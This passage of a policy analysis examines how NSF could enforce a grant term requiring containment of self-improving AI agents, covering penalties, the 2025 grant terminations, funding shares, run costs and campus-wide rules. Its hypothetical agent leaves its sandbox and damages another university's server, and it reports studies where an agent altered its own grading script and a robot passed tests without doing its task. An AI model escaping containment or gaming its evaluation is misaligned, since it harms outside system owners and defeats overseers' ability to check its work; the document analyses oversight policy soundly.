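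Audits are frequent but focus on spending and reporting. Every organisation that spends at least $1 million of federal money in a year needs an annual audit by an outside firm, and NSF's own audits build on the results. The auditors treat all of a university's federal research grants as one group and test a sample, mostly to see whether the costs were allowable and the reports arrived. If the university spends $300 million a year on federal research, this project is less than a tenth of one percent of the total, so it may not be sampled, and if it were, accountants would be checking its invoices.

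Site visits are much rarer. Term 32 lets NSF visit at any reasonable time to review a project's accomplishments and its "management control systems", which could plausibly include a sandbox. NSF has chosen most institutions for these visits by financial risk, and seems to have made a few dozen visits a year in the 2010s. At 30 a year, it would need a century to visit each of the roughly 3,000 organisations it funds. Program officers also visit large research centres to review the science, but a $600,000 grant is rarely large enough to justify a visit.

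The remaining way to detect a breach is for someone to report it. The student could call the Inspector General's hotline, and Term 43 requires the university to tell its employees in writing that federal law protects them from reprisals for disclosing certain things, including gross mismanagement of a grant, a substantial and specific danger to public safety, and breaches of a law, rule or regulation related to the grant. A broken award term isn't clearly a "rule", and a student on a fellowship isn't clearly an employee, so NSF should state in a safety term that reports of agent accidents count as protected disclosures. The law can't do much about the student's main worry, that the PI writes the recommendation letters.

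The other university might also notice the missing files and trace the login. It would have no reason to connect the incident to NSF unless it found a paper about the agent. Term 28 requires such a paper to acknowledge NSF's support and give the award number.

The Inspector General sometimes checks whether universities follow non-financial terms. But its reviews of the training rule and the harassment term each came about seven years after the requirement took effect, long after a three-year grant would have ended.

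### Penalties, from mild to severe

If the student graduates and calls the hotline in February of the third year, the university will already have spent about $483,000 of the grant, assuming it spends at an even rate. The Uniform Guidance lists the remedies for a breach, and under it the agency is expected to consider extra conditions first, such as requiring NSF's approval before each new run.

The mildest real penalty is for NSF to withhold payment until the university fixes the problem. The university pays its staff anyway and waits for the money, so the effect is mostly that its administrators put pressure on the PI.

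NSF can also refuse to pay for work connected with the breach. The amount depends on how NSF defines the breach. The agent's time on the cluster might have cost $6,000 in wages and computing. But the university also failed to report the accident for eleven months, during which it spent about $183,000. NSF could claim the larger sum, though the university would certainly contest it.

Term 30 is a precedent for penalising a failure to report. It covers projects in which the university has promised to pay part of the cost. If the university expects to fall short and tells NSF at once, the two can agree on a new plan. If it doesn't tell NSF, it may have to return some or all of the grant, and the failure may be grounds for excluding it from federal funding. A safety term could follow the same pattern by treating a laboratory that reports an accident much more leniently than one that hides it.

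Term 49 allows the PI to be removed, but only for harassment. For a safety breach, NSF would have to persuade the university to propose a new PI, perhaps as a condition of keeping the grant. Replacing the PI penalises the person who hid the accident and lets the student and the project carry on.

Suspension stops the project temporarily. During a suspension, the university can charge NSF only for costs that NSF thinks the university could not reasonably avoid. Termination ends the project permanently, but in February of the third year only about $117,000 remains, less than a fifth of the grant. The later NSF finds a breach, the less money termination takes away. NSF also records terminations in SAM.gov, the government's registration system, where other agencies can see them.

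Debarment goes further by excluding a person or organisation from federal grants and most federal contracts, usually for up to three years. It requires a serious cause, such as wilfully breaching the terms of an award, and the accused gets a chance to respond. NSF might plausibly seek it against a PI who ordered a cover-up. Debarring a whole university would punish thousands of researchers who had no involvement with the agent, so that threat isn't very credible.

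The most expensive penalty would come from a false annual report. If the PI wrote in June that the agent had stayed on isolated machines, the university drew about $133,000 afterwards on the basis of a false report. Under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, the damages are three times the loss, or up to $400,000 here, plus a fine for each claim. A court would have to find that somebody acted knowingly or recklessly and that the false statement mattered to the decision to pay. In Term 35, NSF declares compliance with anti-discrimination law "material" to payment, and it could say the same of a safety term. That declaration alone wouldn't prove that the false statement mattered, and it would carry less weight if NSF had kept paying other laboratories after similar breaches.

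Private people can bring such cases on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, so the student might have a reason to speak up after all. But they can't sue a state this way, which protects many public universities.

### Notice, correction and review

Term 33 gives five grounds for suspending or terminating an award:

- the university broke the terms;
- NSF and the university agree to end the award;
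- the university asks to end it;
- the award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities";
- NSF's deputy director orders it after a finding of research misconduct.

The first ground fits the example. Normally NSF must first tell the university what is wrong and give it a chance to correct it. The university might move the agent back, change the passwords, tell the other university and hand over the logs, and NSF might then let the project finish. That would be a reasonable outcome for an accident but a less satisfactory one for a cover-up, because nobody can correct the eleven months of silence.

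NSF can suspend or terminate a grant without first giving notice when it believes this is reasonable to protect the government's interests. An agent still running out of control on other people's computers would be a good case for this, but an accident that was already over would not.

If NSF terminates a grant, Term 34 gives the university 30 days to request a review, with a full statement of its position. The termination stands while NSF decides. The university might therefore win its appeal after the student has left and the PI has let the research engineer go.

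The Draft GFA would change some of this. According to FASEB (2026), the October version drops "changes in priorities", which the June draft included as a ground for termination. It also makes written notice and a chance to correct the problem standard practice, where the June draft provided for notice "in most instances". It lists the factors NSF will consider, including staff safety and the continuity of the research, before it replaces a PI or cuts, suspends or terminates an award.

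FASEB's main objection is that the draft would still let NSF end awards over its priorities. The draft allows termination under section 200.340 of the Uniform Guidance, which already lets an agency end an award that no longer serves its priorities, as long as the award's terms provide for this. A university could reply that the terms no longer do so once NSF deletes the phrase. NSF could answer that the terms incorporate the whole Uniform Guidance, including that section. The argument is circular, and FASEB sensibly proposes that any award NSF might end over priorities should state this at the outset.

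FASEB also notes that the "interest of the government" remains undefined, and wants to limit immediate action to documented emergencies such as threats to safety, fraud or danger to national security. This would still let NSF stop a runaway agent. Officials new to the case would review an appeal, but the Chief Science Officer would make the final decision. That officer also approves new awards, so FASEB's request for someone outside the chain of decision seems fair.

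### An unreported infection at Texas A&M

Federal officials have dealt with a similar failure to report in biology. In February 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning a chamber used in experiments. The university was supposed to report the infection to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) but didn't. The infection became public about 14 months later, after the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked for the university's records. In mid-2007 the CDC halted all of the university's work with the most closely regulated pathogens, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

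An outsider found the breach through a records request; no inspection or annual report had revealed it. The CDC could act regardless of who funded the experiment, because its power came from a law on dangerous pathogens. It could stop work on those pathogens across the whole campus, and the health department could seek fines. NSF can take back its own money but can't fine anyone, and under the illustrative term it could stop only the agents in the funded project.

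The CDC also had specialists who could judge whether a laboratory was safe to reopen. The university presumably took its reporting duties more seriously afterwards, though one case can't show how many other laboratories did.

### The terminations of 2025

NSF has ended grants on a large scale, but not for breaches. In April 2025 it published a new statement of priorities and began ending grants that didn't fit. Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026) puts the total at about 1,600 grants worth more than $1 billion, against an annual budget of $9 billion. The Guardian's *Judge allows Trump to cut more than 1bn* (2025), using figures from Grant Witness, a non-profit that tracks cancelled grants, gives a higher count of nearly 2,000 by November 2025, with 420 reinstated. Grant Witness' *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026) estimated that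 the lost funding still came to about $693 million after reinstatements.

The stated reason was the fourth ground in Term 33. NSF explained in *Updates on priorities* (2025), a page of answers for researchers, that it was ending awards on subjects including diversity, environmental justice and misinformation. The university's research office got an email, and an amendment then moved the award's end date earlier. NSF refused to consider appeals, reasoning that it had not accused anyone of a deficiency, so there was nothing to dispute.

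A university that did nothing wrong got no warning, no chance to correct a fault and no review, which is odd because a university that lets an agent damage a stranger's server is normally entitled to all three.

NSF could also reverse terminations quickly under pressure. On 23 June 2025 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ordered it to reinstate awards to University of California researchers that it had ended by form letter. Within a week NSF had reinstated 114 awards at 45 institutions. It restored the unspent money but kept the original end dates, so a project that had lost two months had to ask for an extension.

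That summer NSF and two other agencies suspended grants worth hundreds of millions of dollars in total to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The administration accused the university of antisemitism and of discriminating against women athletes. NSF had therefore stopped individual research projects over allegations about the university as a whole. According to Science (2025), NSF restored its UCLA grants immediately after Lin ruled on 12 August that her June order covered them too.

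### Where a university can sue

The lawsuits have since made it clearer which court can hear a complaint, which is mostly bad for researchers who want their projects reinstated.

The University of California case, *Thakur v. Trump*, covers two groups of researchers. According to the *Motion for Reconsideration or Reconsideration En Banc* (2025), filed by their lawyers, Farella Braun + Martel, one group's grants ended by form letter and the other's ended because of the perceived viewpoint of their research. The first group argued that the letters were arbitrary, and the second relied on the First Amendment.

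The Tucker Act was an obstacle for the form-letter group. It sends most contract claims against the government to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally can't order an agency to restart a project. In August 2025 the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to grants from the National Institutes of Health. Lin thought her case was different, but in December the Ninth Circuit put that part of her order on hold, and in May it reversed that part in *Thakur v. Trump* (2026). The judges kept the protection for the second group because the cuts seemed aimed at suppressing views the government dislikes, as Bloomberg Government's *Anti-DEI UC Research Grant Cuts Are Likely Unconstitutional* (2026) reports. The Supreme Court left this ruling in place in November, with no public dissent, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over DEI funding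 cuts* (2026). The lawsuit continues.

A second case, brought by physics teachers and other groups, challenges NSF's grant terminations nationally. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation* records that Judge Jia Cobb refused an injunction in September 2025 because complaints about past terminations probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims. In March 2026 she let part of the case proceed. Both sides have asked her to decide it without a trial and were still filing arguments in September 2026.

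In July 2026, Gillies (2026) reported in *Federal Judge Rules Trump Administration Can Not Terminate Billions in Federal Grants* that a judge in Massachusetts had blocked terminations based on a change in priorities. The judge reasoned that a new policy can't retroactively change the terms of a grant, according to Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*. In August an appeals court blocked a mass freeze of grants at the Environmental Protection Agency and other agencies, but held that courts can't force agencies to pay grants out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*).

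The position at the end of 2026 seems to be roughly this.

| Complaint | Likely court | Could it revive the project? |
|---|---|---|
| NSF gave no proper reasons, or there was no breach | Court of Federal Claims | Probably not; the university might win money |
| NSF punished a viewpoint | Ordinary federal court | Yes, as in California |
| NSF adopted an unlawful policy | Ordinary federal court, at least in part | Perhaps for future grants |

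A university that NSF wrongly accused of a safety breach would usually fall in the first row of the table. A court might not rule before the grant ended, so NSF's internal review would matter more. The PI may be worse off than the university. The PI isn't a party to the grant, so a contract claim probably belongs to the university, whose lawyers may prefer to stay on good terms with NSF.

### Does this power help a safety term?

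Since 2025, universities have known that NSF may end a grant early. An administrator who has watched the agency cancel 1,600 projects will probably read a new condition carefully and may even ask which laboratories run AI agents. A condition with no believable penalty would get much less attention, as the 11 institutions without training plans showed.

NSF's 2025 grant terminations are weak evidence that it could enforce a safety term. NSF could act quickly because it ended the grants over their subject, which is stated in the proposal, so it had nothing to investigate. To prove that an agent left its sandbox, NSF would need logs, interviews and someone who understands them.

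Distrust is the larger problem, because a safety term depends on laboratories admitting accidents. The UCLA suspensions gave PIs a good reason not to report them, since they showed that officials would stop research to put pressure on a university over an unrelated matter. Researchers are still in court over NSF's direction. Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit* describes a November suit over the phasing out of the office that funds 64 percent of American social science research.

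An official who wanted to punish a university could also use a safety term as a pretext, by looking for an agent with a missing log file and ending the grant for breach. This termination would be easier to defend than one over diversity research, because a rule about logs has nothing to do with anyone's opinions. The university would have to show that the breach was an excuse, which is hard if the log really is missing.

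One more term would add little to the danger of political use. GC-1 already has 58 terms, and few large universities can be complying perfectly with all of them, so an official looking for an excuse to terminate a grant could already use a late report or an unmarked piece of equipment. In 2025 NSF didn't need such an excuse, because it terminated grants on the priorities ground, which doesn't require a breach. A termination for breach at least comes with notice and a review.

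The effect on reporting therefore seems the more serious problem, and careful drafting could reduce it. NSF could promise in the term that it won't suspend or terminate an award because of an accident that the university reported on time, unless the agent is still causing harm or the university refuses to fix the fault. Universities would know that an administration could still end the same grant over priorities, but a PI nervous about reporting could at least show the promise to the department's lawyer.

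### Who would judge the plan

NSF also needs staff who can tell a good containment plan from a bad one. In February 2025 the agency dismissed 168 employees in one day and later reinstated about half of them. Others left through buyouts and early retirement. If NSF had about 1,700 employees before the cuts, the 65 percent that Cobb reported remaining would be roughly 1,100.

NSF has traditionally borrowed many program officers from universities for a few years at a time. In 2025 it planned to cut most of those posts, which are held by the program officers most likely to have run an AI agent recently.

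The amount of work would be manageable. If 300 projects a year came under the term (the invented figure used earlier) and each plan took an hour to read, the reading would take 300 hours, less than two months of one person's time. Investigating a breach would take longer, perhaps a week or two to review logs and interview people, but there should be few breaches. NSF would need two or three people with the right experience, whom it probably still has in its computing directorate, and they would need time set aside for the work and direct access to the grants officers. If NSF can't spare them, it could ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for help or pay outside engineers to read the logs, as it already asks outside scientists to read proposals.

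The Inspector General's experienced investigators know how to interview a frightened student and trace a payment, but they would need the same technical help. In the example, the case might depend on whether the password was in a folder that the approved plan allowed the agent to read. If it was, the outside approver made a mistake and the plan needs changing; if it wasn't, the laboratory ignored the plan. An engineer who works with agents could probably answer that in an afternoon, while a grants officer would have to rely on the university's explanation.

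## How much self-improving AI research NSF money reaches

NSF pays for most of the federally funded basic computer science at American universities, but AI companies spend far more than NSF does. A safety term in NSF grants would therefore cover a fair number of academic laboratories but only a small share of the work on self-improving agents. Some experiments in those laboratories could also fall outside the term, because one run of a self-improving agent can cost less than 3 percent of an $800,000 grant, and a PI could often pay for it with other money.

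### NSF's share of the money

NSF reported spending $635.65 million on AI in fiscal year 2024, a little over half of it in the computing directorate. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), NSF asks for $655.23 million for AI, the same as it requested for 2026. *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026), from AAU, an association of leading research universities, gives a round figure of $700 million a year.

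| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, AI only | $0.64 billion | Fiscal year 2024 |
| NSF's computing directorate, all research | $0.91 billion | Fiscal year 2024 |
| NSF, everything | $8.75 billion | Fiscal year 2026 |
| Computing research at 24 federal agencies | Just over $10 billion | Each year |
| Alphabet, all research and development | About $49 billion | 2024 |

The last figure, from the annual report of Google's parent company, Alphabet, covers much besides AI. Meta reported about $44 billion for the same year. Alphabet spent the equivalent of NSF's whole AI budget about every five days.

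NSF's share looks much larger within universities. Its budget documents have for years put its share of federal support for basic academic computer science at around 80 percent, and the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* describes it as a major federal funder of the field. An American professor with a federal grant for basic research on AI agents probably got it from NSF. But the 80 percent leaves out applied work, including much of what the military funds. NSF's computing directorate accounts for less than a tenth of the total for all federal computing research given in CASC's *Joint Society Thank You to Appropriators Jan 2026* (2026), a letter from scientific societies to Congress. To reach the rest, OMB would have to put a safety term in the Uniform Guidance.

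Much of NSF's AI money also goes to scientists who use AI but don't build it. Under the 2026 request, the computing directorate's AI funding would fall from $342 million to $285 million, while biology's would rise from $20 million to $50 million. Even if NSF had spent its entire 2024 AI budget on $800,000 awards, it could have made only about 800. The 300 projects a year in the earlier cost estimates would be more than a third of that, so 300 is probably too high.

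NSF's budget could shrink. Congress gave it $8.75 billion for 2026 after the administration had asked for $3.9 billion, and the administration wants about $4 billion for 2027, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Under that request, AI would take about a sixth of NSF's ordinary budget, up from less than a tenth. The computing directorate would still lose much of its funding in a cut of this size. The 2026 request would have reduced its research budget from $852 million to $345 million, according to government statistics in NCSES's *Federal budget authority for General science and basic research*. A smaller NSF would have less influence over universities, whatever its grant terms required.

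According to AIMBE (2026), an organisation of medical and biological engineers, the number of NSF grants has already fallen by 21 percent, to 8,377 in fiscal year 2025, when NSF funded 1,621 colleges, universities and other institutions.

### Who pays for the papers

Spending figures don't show how many self-improving agents NSF pays for. The funding acknowledgements in research papers are more direct evidence, but nobody seems to have counted them.

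The best list to start from is in a census of evaluation methods, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026). Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173 papers posted up to 17 October 2026, 114 of which described a working system that the researchers had run. Of the 173, 16 appeared in the first half of 2026, 51 in September, and 55 in the first seventeen days of October. The census records how researchers tested the claims in each study but not who funded it.

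Three papers give a first impression of the funding.

| Paper | Funders named | NSF named? |
|---|---|---|
| *Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025 | Vector Institute, Canadian public funders, Schmidt Futures, a private donor | No |
| *Hyperagents*, 2026 | None | No |
| *Mendel Gödel Machine*, 2026 | German public funders, China Scholarship Council | No |

None of the three papers names NSF. Two name other funders, and the Darwin Gödel Machine paper also credits companies that sponsor the Vector Institute. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) thanks two people for supporting the work but names no grant, perhaps because an employer paid for it.

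This is a convenience sample of related papers on coding agents that rewrite themselves. Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune worked on the first two, and the funders named in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) suggest a group in Germany, so NSF was unlikely to appear often. Even in a random sample, zero out of three would be compatible with a true share as high as 63 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

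American universities do this kind of work. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026), by researchers at Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, San Diego, describes a coding agent they built that rewrites its own scaffolding. The system predicts which proposed edits are worth testing before it runs them.

Someone could get a much better estimate in about ten hours by reading the acknowledgements of all 114 studies, at five minutes each. That estimate could still be too high, because a paper may credit NSF only for a student's fellowship, which GC-1 doesn't cover. It could also be too low, because the search missed 18 of the 20 well-known studies that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, including *Darwin Gödel Machine* and *Hyperagents*.

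The list also includes systems that use the method to read heart traces, trade shares, recommend products and steer robots. NSF might fund some of these through its engineering or biology programmes, so a containment section that appeared only in the computing directorate's calls would miss them.

### What one run costs

Zhang and colleagues estimated that one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks. They paid most of this to the companies whose models the agent used. The $22,000 is 2.75 percent of an $800,000 grant, the maximum for a smaller project in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call.

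Later work was cheaper. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a system in which several agents share what they learn and compares it with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers estimated that a full run of either method costs about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot. Most of that pays for testing each new version. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $370 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $120 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while 60 Polyglot tasks cost $60 and $20, respectively.

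| Run | Estimated cost | Share of an $800,000 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench, original estimate | $22,000 | 2.75% |
| Either method on SWE-bench, later estimate | $13,000 | 1.6% |
| Either method on Polyglot, later estimate | $1,500 | 0.2% |

These are the costs of a finished run. A laboratory will probably need several failed or partial runs first, and salaries will cost far more than any single run.

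The figures also matter for the spending limit in a containment plan. In the earlier example of a good risk statement, a relay cut off the agent's spending at $200 a day. The original Darwin Gödel Machine run cost about $1,600 a day for two weeks, so it would have taken almost four months under that limit. The outside approver should expect a PI to want a higher one.

### Moving a run off the grant

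A PI who didn't want to write a containment plan could pay for the run with gift money, which usually comes with few conditions. AI companies also give researchers free credits for their models. A student could run the Polyglot version on a personal account for about the price of a good laptop.

Even if someone else pays for the model, the run may still be part of the NSF project. The illustrative term covers agents "in the project", which arguably includes agents in any run that pursues the proposal's aims. The case for including the run is stronger if NSF pays the student who supervises it. To argue convincingly that the term doesn't apply, the PI would have to use people whom the grant doesn't pay and treat the run as separate research.

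A PI who credits NSF in the paper, as the grant requires, will struggle to claim later that the run was separate from the grant. But if they leave NSF out, they can't present the paper as a result of the grant when applying for the next one.

Whether that is worth it depends on what the run costs. Suppose the term takes 100 hours of work per project, the invented figure used earlier. Moving a large SWE-bench run to gift money would save those hours but use up $13,000 to $22,000 that most laboratories would rather keep for other things. Moving a Polyglot run would save the same hours for about $1,500. So laboratories would be more likely to keep expensive runs under the term than cheap ones. But a cheap run isn't necessarily safer, since the danger depends on what the agent can reach.

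NSF could make evasion harder by defining the project by who does the work and what equipment they use, instead of by the expenses charged to the award. The award term might cover any self-improving agent that someone runs during time charged to the award or on equipment bought with it. It would still not cover a student working on a personal laptop at the weekend, and NSF would have no good way of detecting that work.

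### Conditions that reach beyond the project

Several existing rules deal with the same problem by applying to work that the government didn't fund.

The 2014 federal policy on dual-use biology is the broadest model. It applies to institutions that take federal money for life-science research, and it covers their work with 15 listed pathogens and toxins even if a company or charity pays for the experiment. An institution that ignores the policy can lose federal life-science funding. Similarly, an institution with any NIH support for synthetic DNA research must follow the NIH guidelines in all its synthetic DNA research.

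Federal rules require an ethics review for human-subjects studies that the government funds, and many universities voluntarily review all their other human-subjects studies too. The standard agreement with the government used to include a box that a university could tick to put all this research under the federal rules. Many universities left the box blank but reviewed everything anyway, which suggests that they objected less to the reviews than to giving the government power over privately funded work.

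Term 49 requires the university to notify NSF of a harassment finding against the PI, whether or not the harassment was connected with the award.

| Model | AI version | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policy | Any university that takes NSF money for AI research contains every self-improving agent on campus | Covers research that NSF has no part in |
| Human-subjects review | The university adopts the same containment rule for all its laboratories | NSF can't enforce it outside its own awards |
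| Harassment notice | The university reports any accident with an agent run by the PI, whoever paid | Gives PIs another reason to hide accidents |

There are fairly strong practical reasons for a campus-wide rule. An escaped agent does the same damage regardless of who funded it, and laboratories with different funders often share a computing cluster. A single rule would also spare administrators from working out which grant paid for which run. Most importantly, it would remove the incentive to move experiments onto gift money.

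The objection to a campus-wide incident rule is that NSF would be regulating research it doesn't pay for, and companies that do pay for it may not want a federal agency reading reports on confidential work. A court would also look harder at a condition that reaches outside the funded project. The dual-use policy stayed manageable because it applied to a short list of germs that few laboratories handle. Coding agents are common across campuses, so a campus-wide rule could produce reports about minor systems such as a library chatbot.

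There is also less evidence of danger than there was for pathogens. In 24 of the 114 studies Chen and colleagues examined, the researchers reported that apparent gains held up only partly, or not at all, under a separate test. In one, the agent altered the script meant to grade it. In another, a robot's changes passed their tests for 123 rounds without the robot ever completing its task. These failures damaged the experiments themselves. Chen and colleagues weren't looking for accidents that hurt outsiders, so their list can't show how common those are. Still, it gives NSF little support for a rule covering a whole university.

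For now, it is probably better to apply the full term only to NSF's own projects, defined by their people and machines, and leave the rest to universities. NSF could publish a model policy for universities to adopt across all their laboratories. Many would have a reason to adopt it, since a university would have to deal with the owner of a damaged server even if a donor had paid for the run. If serious accidents in privately funded laboratories became common, the dual-use model would be easier to justify.

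### Computing that NSF helps to provide

NSF also has some influence over researchers without NSF grants, because it helps provide public computers. The best-known example is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which NSF and other agencies launched as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers at American institutions can apply for computing time, data and access to AI models without having an NSF grant. Companies donate some of these resources. AAU lists the pilot as one of NSF's two major AI initiatives.

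A computer's terms of use could include a safety rule, and in some ways they suit this purpose better than a grant. The computer's operator can refuse an account, limit what a program can reach and stop it immediately, whereas NSF normally has to give notice before suspending an award. The operator also sees which addresses a program contacts. Applicants could say whether they plan to run a self-improving agent, and the operator could then apply the network limits, logging and automatic stop from the illustrative term.

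The PI wouldn't have to build the barriers or persuade a colleague to check them, and a small college would get the same protection as a rich university, so some PIs might prefer the public computer.

NSF would have to write the rule into its agreements with the organisations that run the computers. GC-1 wouldn't cover many of these because they are cooperative agreements. The extra question on the application form would also need OMB's approval.

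The rule would matter most for agents that train a successor model, since these need many graphics processors for a long time. It would do little about agents like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which need only an ordinary computer and an account with a model provider. If the public resource supplied that account, the resource's terms could still apply. Otherwise, a PI who disliked the rule could run the agent elsewhere.

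In its 2027 request, NSF proposes investing in "AI Test Beds", secure settings where researchers can develop and evaluate AI in realistic conditions. A test bed with fake websites and passwords would be a good place to let an agent misbehave, and it would give PIs an alternative to asking for open internet access.

### Outside NSF's reach

Even a well-drafted grant term, backed by terms of use on every public computer, would not cover the organisations with the strongest models, because AI companies don't need NSF money for their own research.

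Much academic work is also done abroad. The ICLR 2026 Workshop on Recursive Self-Improvement, held at one of the main machine-learning conferences, gives some idea of who leads the field. Tencent and Meta sponsored it, and its nine organisers include people from ByteDance, Tencent, Meta, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and a university in Saudi Arabia. Only one organiser lists a post at an American university, New York University, and that person also lists one at Google DeepMind. But researchers from Yale, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Ohio State also appear on the workshop's page. The workshop's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists 110 papers.

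The safety term would bind a foreign university only for its part of an NSF grant.

People with no institution can also do this work. Anyone can download an open model and run it at home, where no provider can see what the agent does or close their account. The scaffolding code is often free too, and a run costs $1,500 or less, which won't stop many enthusiasts.

NSF can still influence some people it doesn't fund through what its grantees publish. Zhang and colleagues said they would leave out of their release any component that gives an agent elevated access to a computer, and would include a sandbox by default. Many hobbyists who download such a package won't take the trouble to remove the sandbox. A grant term requiring the same of NSF-funded releases would therefore protect some computers used outside NSF-funded work.
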